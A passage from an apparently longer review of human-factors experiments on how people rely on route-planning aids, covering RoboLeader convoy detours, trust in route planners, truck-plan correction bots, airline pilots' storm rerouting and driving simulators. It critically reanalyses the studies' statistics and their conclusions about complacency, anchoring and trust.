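| Incorrect acceptances (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Incorrect rejections (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct choices (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Seconds to respond to a wrong recommendation | 7.63 | 7.20 | 7.89 |
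| Seconds to respond when accepting it | 8.04 | 6.09 | 7.90 |
| Trust in RoboLeader (12 to 84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 64.70 | 65.19 | 60.70 |

The response times in the fourth row come from the report's later comparison of the two experiments. An earlier table gives 3 to 4 seconds for the same decisions, which cannot be right if accepting and rejecting both took longer than that. The report contains no explanation for the lower figures, which may exclude the time before participants acknowledged the message.

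Participants who saw a reason but not the age accepted far fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation (p = .001), and fewer than those who saw both the reason and the age (p = .016). Wright reports an overall difference among the three groups, F(2, 34.8) = 7.96, p = .001, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The difference of 0.60 between the "recommendation only" and "reason and age" groups is smaller than its standard error of about 0.73, so there is no good evidence that these two groups differ.

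The averages don't show how much participants differed within each group. Six of the 20 participants in the "recommendation only" group accepted every wrong recommendation, as did two in the "reason and age" group and none in the "reason" group. Without these eight people, the averages become about 2.1 for "recommendation only", 1.1 for "reason" and 2.3 for "reason and age". Much of the benefit of giving a reason may therefore have come from stopping a few people from accepting every wrong recommendation.

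Seeing the age did not harm everyone's performance either. Twelve participants made all 18 choices correctly, and six of them were in the "reason and age" group. The other six came from the other two groups, which had 40 people in total.

Participants who were given no reasons for the recommendations accepted 93% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. If they had been guessing, the two percentages would have been about the same. Wright and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this group performed no better than chance, because half of its members accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations.

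Giving a reason clearly reduced incorrect acceptances, but its effect on correct choices overall is less certain. The "reason" group made 1.6 more correct choices than the "recommendation only" group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .053), and the test across all three groups was not significant (p = .145). The experiment was too small to establish how much the reason improved total performance.

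#### Trust and workload

The group that made the best choices trusted RoboLeader least, scoring significantly lower on trust than the "reason and age" group (p = .029) but not the "recommendation only" group. It also found RoboLeader less usable than the other two groups did. Participants filled in the questionnaire after all three missions, so those who had noticed more of RoboLeader's errors may have rated it lower for them, arguably with good reason, since it was wrong a third of the time.

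The groups did not differ significantly in overall workload or in the physical signs of mental effort that the researchers measured, which were pupil size and the number and length of eye fixations. The "reason and age" group gave the lowest ratings for time pressure and frustration, but these differences were not significant after correcting for testing six subscales.

Low time pressure does not fit well with the idea that the age of the report overwhelmed participants, since overwhelmed people would normally feel more time pressure. Wright and colleagues suggest that it may mean participants had disengaged from the task. They also suggest that high workload may explain the errors of the "recommendation only" group. If both low and high workload can indicate complacency, the workload scores cannot be evidence against it.

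They also propose that the "reason and age" group neglected route decisions to watch the surroundings, because this group did better on command's questions about the surroundings. However, all three groups spotted about 45 enemies on average, and the simulation paused during each route decision. Participants could have paid less attention to command's messages while driving, but they didn't have to watch the road while choosing a route.

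### Experiment 2: more hazards on the map

In Experiment 2, icons also marked possible hazards on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons became longer, listing each hazard and its weight in the recommendation (high, medium or low). In the "reason and age" group, each hazard also had its own report time.

The groups differed much less this time. They accepted an average of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 wrong recommendations, in the same order as before, and none of the differences was significant. Trust and overall workload did not differ significantly either.

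The percentages below are shown together for both experiments to make the effect of the extra map information easier to see. Each is the average score divided by the number of recommendations of that kind.

| Experiment and group | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct choices (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 14.1 |
| 1, reason | 91% | 19% | 15.7 |
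| 1, reason and age | 94% | 44% | 14.7 |
| 2, recommendation only | 69% | 17% | 13.2 |
| 2, reason | 68% | 15% | 13.3 |
| 2, reason and age | 74% | 25% | 13.4 |

The clearest comparison is between the two "recommendation only" groups, because RoboLeader sent them the same messages. Participants who saw hazards marked on both routes accepted about two fewer wrong recommendations (p < .001) but rejected about three more right ones (p < .001). Their overall acceptance rate was 51%, compared with 80% in the other group, but they did not make more correct choices.

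Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings may offset the harm from poorly chosen explanations. This conclusion depends on looking mainly at incorrect acceptances. They concede that the low number of these in Experiment 2 is "not particularly informative on its own", because the extra icons gave participants more reasons to reject a detour.

The total scores suggest the opposite, because participants who saw a reason made significantly fewer correct choices in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1 (p = .003). All three groups in Experiment 2 averaged just over 13 correct choices, barely more than the 12 they would have made by accepting every recommendation. They also took about four seconds longer to respond to each wrong recommendation.

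The change in errors could matter a great deal on a real road. Participants in Experiment 2 rejected between three and four of the 12 detours they should have taken, and each time the convoy stayed on a more dangerous road. A researcher who counted only incorrect acceptances would call these participants less complacent and miss their incorrect rejections.

Comparisons between the experiments are also less secure than comparisons within them, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. Part of the difference may come from the assurance that detours were at least as safe, which Wright and colleagues mention only for Experiment 1. For the groups that saw reasons, both the messages and the map changed between experiments, so any effect could come from either.

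Some numbers also differ between parts of the report. For example, the average number of incorrect rejections in Experiment 1's "reason and age" group is 0.75 in one table and 0.34 in another. The group's 20 scores are whole numbers, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05 and cannot be 0.34. The researchers may have adjusted extreme scores before comparing the experiments. The changed numbers make the increase in incorrect rejections look slightly larger, but it appears without them too.

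### Individual differences

Wright and colleagues also measured several traits before the missions. In Experiment 1, people who were better at mentally rotating objects made more correct choices, and this ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores. In Experiment 2, people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong recommendations, and working memory accounted for about 8% of the variation. People who scored higher on a spatial orientation test made more correct choices.

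The results for complacency potential are the hardest to interpret. This questionnaire score is meant to show how readily someone will become complacent about automation. It had no significant relation to correct rejections or trust in Experiment 1, but in Experiment 2 it accounted for about 14% of the variation in correct choices. People with higher scores more often failed to reject wrong recommendations, as expected. However, they also rejected more of the right ones and said they trusted RoboLeader less, although high scores are supposed to indicate too much trust.

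These participants may have been worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or there may be a problem with the scoring. According to the report, answers run from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement, with negatively worded items reversed. If the remaining items praise automation, a high total would mean scepticism, although this would not explain why high scorers accepted more wrong recommendations. The original scoring is worth checking before using the result.

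"High" complacency potential is also relative, because the researchers divided participants at the median. The scale runs from 16 to 80, and the highest score in Experiment 2 was 47, just below the midpoint, so the participants classed as "high" included people with moderate scores. Fifteen of the "high" participants were in the "reason" group, compared with 8 and 9 in the other two groups.

Wright and colleagues suggest that individual differences matter more when operators have more information. They found a larger number of statistically significant relationships in Experiment 2, but they did not test whether any relationship was stronger there than in Experiment 1. With this many traits and outcomes, some relationships would be significant by chance in one experiment and not in the other.

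### Complacency, confusion or good judgement

According to Wright and colleagues, the age of a report was ambiguous, and this ambiguity encouraged participants to defer to RoboLeader. The main evidence is the increase from 1.14 to 2.65 incorrect acceptances in Experiment 1. The increase in Experiment 2, from 0.90 to 1.50, was only about 1.4 times its standard error. Adding the age probably did lead to more incorrect acceptances, at least when participants knew little about the detour, but the reason is much less clear.

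Nobody had told participants what to do with the age, a limitation Wright and colleagues acknowledge, so they may have been confused. Unlike a complacent participant, a confused one can work hard and still choose wrongly. The six perfect scores in Experiment 1's "reason and age" group would fit this explanation if some people settled on a good rule, such as always believing command, and others on a bad one.

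Whether operators are confused or complacent matters to a designer, because a sentence of training might clear up confusion, but complacent operators may ignore the training too.

Some participants may also have used the age sensibly. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of clearing each hour, and a participant believes that command is right 90% of the time when it reports whether a hazard is present. Command now says that the road is clear. The chance that the hazard is still there depends on how old RoboLeader's report is:

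- **One hour old.** There was a 90% chance that the hazard remained before command's message, and there is a 50% chance after it.
- **Four hours old.** The chance falls from 66% to 17%.
- **Six hours old.** The chance falls from 53% to 11%.

The one-hour figure comes from comparing two possibilities. The probability that the hazard remains and command is wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that the hazard has cleared and command is right is also 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the participant should think there is an even chance of danger. Taking a detour that is at least as safe is then reasonable, but the experimenters would record it as an incorrect acceptance and therefore as complacency.

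The scoring assumes that command is right. A participant who is certain of this can ignore the age, so how much the age mattered to participants depends on how reliable they thought command was.

Giving extra weight to recent reports would fit the results better than a general habit of discounting old ones. That habit does not explain the results because it would have made participants reject more recommendations of both kinds, and in both experiments the "reason and age" group rejected fewer of each than the "reason" group did. Participants may also have thought that an agent that shows report times must be keeping careful track of events. The higher trust scores in Experiment 1 are consistent with this but do not establish it.

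Researchers could test these explanations by counting errors separately for each report age, since the tables in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* combine them. If most incorrect acceptances followed one-hour-old reports, participants were probably using the age, but if incorrect acceptances were just as common after six-hour-old reports, participants probably ignored the age or did not understand it. A new experiment could also tell half the participants exactly how to use the report time. If their errors fell to the level of the "reason" group, confusion would be the best explanation.

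### Can decision time tell them apart?

Wright and colleagues use decision time to distinguish complacency from honest mistakes. They treat a quick incorrect acceptance as a sign that the participant gave it little thought, and a slow one as a sign that the participant struggled with the information. But they recognize that a decision can also be quick because it was easy. Participants who had already studied the icon and read command's message could have made up their minds before RoboLeader's recommendation arrived.

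The measured time also includes reading the message and finishing whatever the participant was doing on the cameras, as well as deliberation, because the clock starts when the recommendation appears. The messages with reasons were considerably longer in Experiment 2, which would have slowed even someone who read them carelessly.

The results from Experiment 1 do not fit the complacency explanation well. Participants who saw the reason and the age took an average of 7.90 seconds to accept a wrong recommendation, compared with 6.09 seconds for those who saw only the reason. If quick acceptance means complacency, the "reason" group was more complacent when it made mistakes, even though it made the fewest. The slower responses in the "reason and age" group would fit confusion better. These averages come from only 14 and 11 people, because the others accepted no wrong recommendations, and the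 difference was not significant (p = .087).

In Experiment 2 the order appears to reverse, with averages of 14.37 seconds for the "reason" group and 12.39 seconds for the "reason and age" group. Wright and colleagues take the shorter times as a possible sign of complacency. However, another table in the same report gives the second average as 15.70 seconds for the same number of people, with a standard deviation of 11.23 seconds instead of 4.60. A few very slow responses probably explain the gap. The "reason and age" group was faster by one figure and slower by the other, so decision time cannot settle the question.

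The eye-tracking recordings could show whether participants looked at command's message and the report time before they accepted a recommendation. Participants who looked at neither were probably relying on RoboLeader without checking, while those who read both and still accepted were more likely to be confused or to have reached a different judgement. The eye tracker recorded where participants looked 120 times a second, but the analysis used only pupil size and the number and length of fixations, averaged over whole missions.

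### More information without a recommendation

*The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015) examines the amount of information in a different routing task. Participants remotely guided a team of soldiers through a city. At each of ten points they chose between three routes, and they had to finish with at least 5 units of soldier energy left. In a second experiment the team also had a robot, which had to finish with at least 10 units of battery and 10 of fuel.

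Each experiment had 60 participants, divided between three displays:

- **Low information.** Colours on the map showed roughly how demanding each route was.
- **Medium information.** Text boxes and a bar graph added the exact cost of each route.
- **High information.** Another graph added a forecast for the rest of the mission.

With only the soldiers to manage, everyone met the energy target, and the display made no significant difference to total decision time. When they also had to manage the robot, participants with the low-information display spent a total of 92 seconds on the ten decisions, compared with 158 for medium and 183 for high. But they were also more likely to run short of battery or fuel. Of the 20 people who did, 12 had the low-information display, 5 the medium and 3 the high. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

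More information made people slower and more successful here, whereas in the second RoboLeader experiment it made them slower without improving their choices. An important difference is that participants here could compare the exact costs with what the team had left, while the age of a hazard report had no such obvious use. The 2015 task also had no recommendations to accept or reject, so it can show how people use route information but not whether they rely too much on an aid.

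Participants sometimes made poor choices even with useful information. They used about 82 of the 95 units of soldier energy allowed, leaving far more than they needed, while a third of them let the robot run too low. Nobody had told them that the soldiers' target mattered more. With the fullest display, they disagreed about which part of the screen was most helpful, and those who failed often relied on parts that did not suit the task.

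Most participants did not find the forecast graph useful, and Wright and colleagues suggest that participants may not have had enough training to use it. A lack of training could also plausibly explain what happened with RoboLeader's report times.

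## Route planning at a desk: handing over the plan or checking it

RoboLeader's users judged detours for a convoy that was already on the road, but in the desk tasks nothing moves while participants think. In some of these tasks, participants decide who should plan the route, and in others they receive a finished plan and correct it.

People who hand over the planning commit to the system before seeing its route, so their choice shows whether they expect the system or themselves to plan better. If they correct a plan instead, they can keep part of it and change the rest, so researchers measuring reliance have to work out how much the system's proposal influenced the final version.

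### Choosing who plans

De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) studied when people hand route planning over to an automated system. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a study of trust in machine translation, summarizes their experiment. Each participant completed 26 route-planning tasks, with ten planned by hand, ten left to the system, and the last six done in either mode, as the participant chose. Participants also bet on every route and could lose something if the route was bad.

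The researchers measured trust using participants' ratings of it, how often they chose the automatic mode in the last six tasks, and how much they wagered. Strictly, only the ratings measure trust, while the choice of mode measures reliance and the wager measures something between the two.

De Vries and colleagues varied the error rate in both the automatic and manual modes. An experimenter can easily set the system's error rate, but participants draw their own routes in manual mode, so varying their error rate means making the maps harder or controlling what they are told about the quality of their routes.

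Varying both error rates lets researchers test the account, mentioned earlier, in which people weigh trust in the system against self-confidence. Errors by the system should lower trust, errors in manual mode should lower self-confidence, and either change could affect which mode people choose.

Much of the early evidence for this account came from a simulated pasteurization plant. According to *Understanding Is Key*, operators who had more confidence in themselves than in the automation tended to run the plant by hand. But when a fault made manual control too difficult, they switched to the automation even though it was unreliable, which can be the better choice for someone who is doing even worse by hand.

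In the route-planning experiment, participants trusted the system less on all three measures when it made more errors. Other things being equal, they preferred to plan by hand.

A simple comparison of trust and self-confidence explains the preference only if participants thought they were the better planners. Another possibility is a bias towards doing the task oneself. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* suggests representing such a bias by multiplying the term for manual performance by a coefficient:

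P′(manual) = γ × P(manual)

Suppose a participant expects to plan 80% of routes correctly and has a γ of 1.1. The manual option then has a value of 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so the participant will hand over planning only to a system they think is right more than 88% of the time. A γ below 1 describes someone who would rather not plan, perhaps because they have other work to do. The coefficient doesn't explain the preference, and a high γ could reflect enjoyment of the task, a wish for control or a general distrust of machines.

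If planning by hand and using the system produce equally many errors, a participant who prefers to plan by hand loses no accuracy and so is not under-relying on the system. The preference is a disadvantage only when the system is clearly better.

Six choices are also a coarse measure. A participant who is sure one mode is better should choose it all six times, but one who chooses the system twice may be curious, unsure or probability matching.

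The ten compulsory automatic tasks may have made trust fall further than it would in ordinary use, because participants could not reject the system's errors. *Fluency Over Adequacy* describes another experiment in which trust fell much more after participants accepted a wrong suggestion than after they rejected one.

### Trust before anyone knows the result

People often have to decide whether to trust a route planner before they know if its routes are any good. They may have heard other people's opinions, and they can see the routes it draws. In *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, De Vries and Midden compared the influence of these two kinds of information.

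Dutch students acted as dispatchers in London whose task was to send imaginary cars along the quickest routes. They used four route planners that looked identical but supposedly worked differently. The researchers described each planner as endorsed by either a majority or a minority of users. Each planner either consistently favoured main roads or picked routes at random from a set of alternatives. The students did not know London's traffic well enough to judge the routes.

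Participants staked credits on each route, believing that a database of real journeys would determine whether they doubled or lost their stake. They also believed their final total would determine their pay, though everyone received the same amount. They rated their trust in each planner from 1 to 7 before and after using it.

Before using a planner, students trusted it more if a majority had endorsed it. The endorsement no longer affected trust after students had watched the planner consistently favour main roads. If the planner had chosen routes at random, the endorsement still affected trust, and trust had fallen overall.

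De Vries and Midden explain this with the heuristic-systematic model from research on persuasion. In this model, people use simple rules by default, such as "the majority is always right", and examine the evidence more closely when the decision matters. Students could examine a regular pattern, but random routes gave them little reason to abandon the majority's opinion.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. De Vries and Midden analysed consistent and random routes separately and do not report a test of whether the two patterns differed. With random routes, the change in the effect of endorsement was close to significant but did not reach it (F = 2.9, p ≈ .10). They also report 24 students, although most of their statistics imply 32.

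Consistency is also poor evidence of quality, since a planner that always chooses main roads may always produce slow routes. The students may have assumed there was a good reason for the routes, such as avoiding roadworks, but nothing they saw could confirm this. They had no information about the planner's accuracy, so they could not calibrate their trust to it.

*Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation* (De Vries and Midden, 2008) added the choice between manual and automatic mode. In the first experiment, a favourable evaluation of the planner raised trust and an unfavourable one lowered it, but neither changed how often participants chose the automatic mode. It made no difference whether a majority or a minority held the favourable opinion. De Vries and Midden suspected that the routes on the screen had interfered by giving participants something else to judge.

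In the second experiment, the researchers hid the routes, and majority support then affected both trust and the choice of mode. This fits their explanation for why majority support had no effect earlier. The explanation accounts less well for why the evaluation in the first experiment changed what participants said about the planner but not how they used it. A favorable evaluation may not be enough to stop people from planning by hand if they prefer it.

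De Vries, van den Berg and Midden (2015) returned to the question in *Assessing technology in the absence of proof* with three more experiments, measuring trust with both ratings and staked credits. Consistent routes, but not inconsistent ones, again outweighed other people's opinions in their effect on trust. The third experiment also varied face validity (here, how sensible the planner's behaviour looked). Participants trusted a sensible-looking planner more, but consistency had much the same effect either way.

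De Vries and colleagues conclude that letting novices infer how a system works may foster initial trust. That would help when people are reluctant to try a good planner, but it would foster just as much trust in a bad planner if its routes were regular and looked plausible.

### Correcting a truck plan

In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) gave participants a finished plan to improve. They recruited 247 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their average age was 39, and about three quarters had at least a four-year degree.

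Participants assigned trucks to delivery regions to earn as much revenue as possible. A long-haul truck could cover up to three adjoining regions and a short-haul truck up to two. Standard, refrigerated and hazardous-materials trucks each had their own deliveries. The screen showed a map, a table of the revenue each type of truck could earn in each region, and a plan from a simulated "bot".

Each participant worked through four maps, each with a different bot. The bots' plans were worth 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the points in the best possible plan. Frame and colleagues designed the poor plans to look plausible but contain faults that a careful novice could find. Participants changed whatever they thought was wrong, with no time limit, and then rated their trust in the bot.

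Participants trusted the perfect bot significantly more than the 40% bot, and when they ranked the bots afterwards, they tended to prefer the more accurate ones. They therefore noticed some of the difference in quality, but accuracy accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Trust also fell after the first map, whatever the bot's accuracy.

Participants' final plans were significantly better with the perfect bot than with any other bot. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the bot's plan, starting from it and adjusting too little, even when they distrusted the bot.

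The table shows how much of the variation in final plans and in trust the bot's accuracy explained on each map.

| Map | Variation in final plans | Variation in trust |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Second | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Third | 1% | 2% |
| Fourth | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The bot's plan correlated significantly with the final plan on the first two maps but not on the last two. Frame and colleagues think participants may have relied less on the bots as their trust declined. This is possible, but the change could also be due to chance. The correlation fell from about .18 on the first map to .06 on the last, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. Combining the first two maps and comparing them with the last two gives a difference of about 1.9 standard errors, still just short of the usual threshold for significance.

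Frame and colleagues report which explanations of the algorithm people liked and understood, but they report no test of whether any of them led to better corrections. Before the task, each participant received either no explanation or one presented as text, a flowchart or annotated tables. Afterwards, 40% ranked the written explanation first, but more people favoured the tables when they answered in their own words.

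### Was it anchoring?

The small percentages in the table are difficult to square with strong anchoring. To see what they mean in points, suppose that the standard deviation of participants' scores was 20 points. The four levels of bot accuracy have a standard deviation of 22.4 points if they are equally common. The slope on the first map is then:

0.18 × (20 ÷ 22.4) = 0.16

A bot plan that scores 10 points lower is associated with a final plan that scores 1.6 points lower. Participants' average score on each map was between 72.5% and 76.9%. Taking 75% as typical, a perfect bot plan would lead to a final score of about 80%, and a bot plan scoring 40% would lead to one of about 70%.

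On these figures, participants added 30 points to the worst plan and took 20 points off the perfect one. Doubling the assumed spread of scores to 40 points, close to the maximum possible, only changes the results to about 85% and 65%. The straight line may somewhat understate the scores with perfect bots, but many participants must have replaced good assignments with worse ones, which in other routing tasks is called rejecting correct suggestions. Anchoring does not explain this, because someone firmly anchored on a perfect plan would keep it.

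Anchoring should also produce a steady decline, with a 40% plan doing more damage than an 80% plan. Frame and colleagues report that the perfect bot differed from the other three, which did not differ significantly from each other.

Either anchoring or inattention could explain even a clear decline. Someone who submits the bot's plan unchanged receives the bot's score, so a few inattentive people are enough to link participants' average score to the bot's. The invented figures above would also arise if 16% of participants changed nothing and the other 84% ignored the bot and scored 76% on their own. A few uncritical participants may also account for much of the RoboLeader result. The distribution of scores would help distinguish the two explanations, because anchoring should move most participants a little towards the bot's plan, while inattention should leave a cluster of plans identical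 to it.

A third explanation is that a worse plan takes more work to repair. It has more wrong assignments, and moving one truck can force changes elsewhere because each truck's regions must adjoin. If participants stop after about the same amount of effort, they will leave more errors in the worse plan even if the plan doesn't influence their thinking. Frame and colleagues acknowledge that checking may be harder when the recommendations are poor.

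The experiment also had no group that planned from a blank map, so it cannot show whether the imperfect bots did any harm. Even the 40% bot helped if people working alone average 60%, but it made them slightly worse if they average 76%. If the four levels were equally common, accepting every plan unchanged would average 70%, so checking gained participants only 2.5 to 7 points.

Researchers have such a baseline for the travelling salesman problem, in which people look for the shortest tour through a set of cities. In *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026), unaided people's tours were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible tour with 10 cities and 11% longer with 24. These percentages don't apply to truck allocation, which has different rules and scoring, but similar figures for the truck task would have been easy to collect.

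Frame and colleagues go too far when they advise that a system well short of perfect may reduce performance and needs improvement before use, because many imperfect systems could still outperform an unaided planner.

A further experiment could separate anchoring from effort by offering some participants a much larger bonus for a good plan. The bonus should help people who stopped because they were tired of the task. It should be less help to people whose alternatives were limited by seeing the bot's plan.

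The main statistical tests also need clarification. Their degrees of freedom, 3 and 261, fit a repeated-measures analysis of 88 people, since (4 − 1) × (88 − 1) = 261. With all 247 participants, the second value would be 738. The figures in the table fit the full sample, which is one reason to give them more weight than the tests.

### Familiarity with routing

People who said they were familiar with route planning trusted the bots more (r = .230) and produced worse plans (r = −.230). Familiarity with algorithms was more strongly correlated with worse plans (r = −.337) and slightly more strongly correlated with trust (r = .247). Frame and colleagues suggest that these participants trusted the bots too much and so relied on inaccurate ones.

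The result for routing largely disappears on closer inspection. The two kinds of familiarity were closely related (r = .743), so most people who claimed one also claimed the other. The published correlations are enough to calculate the link between routing familiarity and plan quality among people equally familiar with algorithms:

[−.230 − (−.337 × .743)] ÷ √[(1 − .337²) × (1 − .743²)] = .03

This is practically zero. The same calculation for algorithm familiarity, holding routing familiarity constant, gives about −.26, so that relationship does need an explanation.

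Excessive trust is one possible explanation. Another is a habit of choosing high ratings without much thought. Someone with this habit would rate their knowledge of algorithms and routing highly, report high trust, and probably make a poor plan. That would produce all four correlations even if trust had no effect on the plans. Participants had to pass a screening test, which should have removed the most careless of them but perhaps not those who were only in a hurry.

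A third of the sample said they were highly familiar with maps or routing, but self-reported familiarity is not the same as expertise. These participants were members of the general public, and Frame and colleagues warn that professional dispatchers might be more motivated. A short test of routing skill would have been better than self-ratings.

### Pilots with and without a suggested route

An older experiment has the comparison group that the truck study lacks. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the planning software:

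- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route on the map, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival time.
- **Suggestion on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The computer also displayed a route at the start, before the pilot had asked for anything.

Each pilot handled the same four cases. The table gives the number out of ten who made each choice.

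| Case and choice | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2: a northern route, which saved fuel | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3: the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4: a northern route like the computer's | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the third case, the software proposed a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. When the software displayed this route automatically, four of ten pilots chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to sketch their own. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it reflects a difference of only three pilots, and a difference at least this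 large between two groups of ten would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

The comments pilots made aloud as they worked are better evidence than the count. In the first case, those who sketched had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in at the point where the flight could turn south and saw how close the shorter path came to the storm. Six of them took a wider detour. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map, thought it looked fine and accepted it. All the northern routes in this case were reasonable, so accepting the suggestion did no harm.

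In the third case, the pilots given an automatic suggestion still explored alternatives. Nine of the ten worked out detours in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who could request a route. Several found the better western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then returned to the computer's route, which they examined less critically. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

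Layton and colleagues therefore consider the label "overreliance" too shallow. The pilots who chose the eastern route had the information to reject it, so their choice fits the definition of over-reliance used here, but the label does not explain how they reached it. The explanation is closer to anchoring, except that these pilots compared the suggested route unevenly with the alternatives rather than adjusting it too little. They rejected another route for a single fault and kept the suggestion by default.

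Withholding the suggestion also led to some poor routes. In the second case, four of the pilots who sketched chose a southern route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in this group had not looked at the winds. In the third case, one pilot sketched the poor eastern route without prompting, and another went so far round the storm that he used 24% more fuel than he needed.

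Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, conclude from their work with the 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can change how that person sees the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare the two routes, which requires looking at the weather. They also warn that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one.

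## Driving simulators: following directions that may be wrong

The airline pilots who rerouted flights around storms could sketch a path, then review and discard it before anyone flew it. Drivers have to choose while the car is moving, and they may discover a mistake only after the turn. A driving simulator recreates this situation. It shows participants film of real streets or a computer-generated city, gives them directions or traffic reports through an aid, and records which way they go. Some simulators have a steering wheel and pedals, while others ask participants only to choose the next road.

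Driving takes attention that a person at a desk could use to check the aid, and listening to the aid can also interfere with driving. Dalton et al. found that following simple spoken directions did not significantly interfere with driving in a simulator, but following complex directions did.

Drivers can catch the aid's mistakes by reading road signs, but a simulator has no equivalent of the click log in the space capsule task. A sign is in plain view for a few seconds, and the computer records whether the car turned but not whether the driver read the sign.

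A turn is also harder to undo than a truck assignment. The planners could reassign a truck and then change their minds, but a driver who turns into a traffic jam has to sit in it. This may be one reason people behave differently in a simulator than they expect to. In a study of electronic message signs above highways, Ardeshiri, Jeihani and Peeta (2015) found that drivers' route choices in a simulator differed significantly from the choices they had stated in a questionnaire.

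### Seattle and New City

In the 1990s, Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz used a simulator at the research organization Battelle to find out how accurate traffic information must be before drivers will accept it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes the experiment in full. The 48 participants were aged 18 to 35 and knew Seattle's roads.

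Participants chose the route but did not steer. One screen played film of the road ahead in real time, and a touchscreen showed a map with a moving dot for the car. Participants touched the next stretch of road, or link, and confirmed their choice, after which they could not change it. All 33 possible routes were seven links long.

The aid reported how heavy the traffic was on any link the driver asked about. Drivers could ask as often as they liked, free of charge, and had to ask about each link before driving it. The aid did not recommend a route, so it was closer to the map in Convoy Leader than to RoboLeader.

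Drivers began each trip with a potential bonus of $15. Each link that was not on the best route cost them between 5 cents and $2.14, in proportion to the time lost. Each link with heavy traffic cost them half of the remaining bonus, so a driver who ran into heavy traffic before making any other mistake lost $7.50.

Every driver made four trips. The traffic reports were all correct on the first two. On the last two, the reports were 71% accurate (five of seven links) for half the drivers and 43% accurate (three of seven) for the other half. Each driver made one trip with accurate reports and one with inaccurate reports in Seattle, and one of each in "New City", an invented place with the same road network. To create New City, the researchers rotated Seattle's map by 90 degrees and used film of other roads in the region.

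Drivers lost less money when the reports were accurate. They also asked fewer questions (27.3 per trip, compared with 34.8) and kept closer to the route they had drawn before setting out (65% of links, compared with 48%). Kantowitz and colleagues conclude that information with 71% accuracy "remains acceptable and useful", that 43% is too low, and that designers should aim for more than 71%.

The evidence for 71% as a minimum is weaker than this advice suggests. Nobody drove without the aid, so the experiment cannot show whether drivers with 71% accurate reports did better than they would have without it. The penalties are also a poor measure of reliance. A driver who believes a false report of light traffic loses half the remaining bonus, so inaccurate reports would raise the penalties even if drivers trusted the aid as much as before.

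Drivers also had little room to do worse, because even with perfect information their average penalty was about $9.50 out of a maximum of $13. Kantowitz and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling when they compare the two cities. They don't separately test the difference in penalties between the 43% and 71% reports, and the ceiling makes it hard to tell how much more harm the 43% reports did.

Reports that are 71% accurate may be no more accurate than always guessing light traffic, since most links had light traffic. If, for example, 6 of the 31 links had heavy traffic, that guess would be right 81% of the time. The reports could still help by warning of some jams, but a driver would have good reason to treat them cautiously.

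#### Familiar streets

With perfectly accurate reports, drivers lost an average of $10.34 in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. They asked about as many questions in both places, so a lack of information does not explain the difference. Kantowitz and colleagues suggest that drivers in Seattle discounted the reports in favour of what they already believed about the city's traffic. Drivers also rated their self-confidence higher in Seattle (76.6 out of 100) than in New City (71.7). If this explanation is right, the drivers under-relied on the reports, which were always correct on these trips, and trusted local knowledge that was sometimes wrong.

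The film may also have contributed to the difference. Drivers estimated that a link took 2.5 minutes in Seattle and 2.2 minutes in New City. If Seattle's links did take longer, a wrong choice there could have wasted more time and therefore cost more money. Comparing the running times of the two sets of film would show whether they took longer.

Earlier simulator studies produced conflicting results on familiarity with the road network. Bonsall and Parry (1991) found that drivers accepted less advice as they got to know an invented network, while Allen and colleagues (1991) found no effect of familiarity in a real one. Kantowitz and colleagues point out that people who learn an invented network by driving through it with an aid are also learning about the aid. These drivers may accept less advice because they know the roads better or because they have seen the aid make mistakes.

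### Losing trust and regaining it

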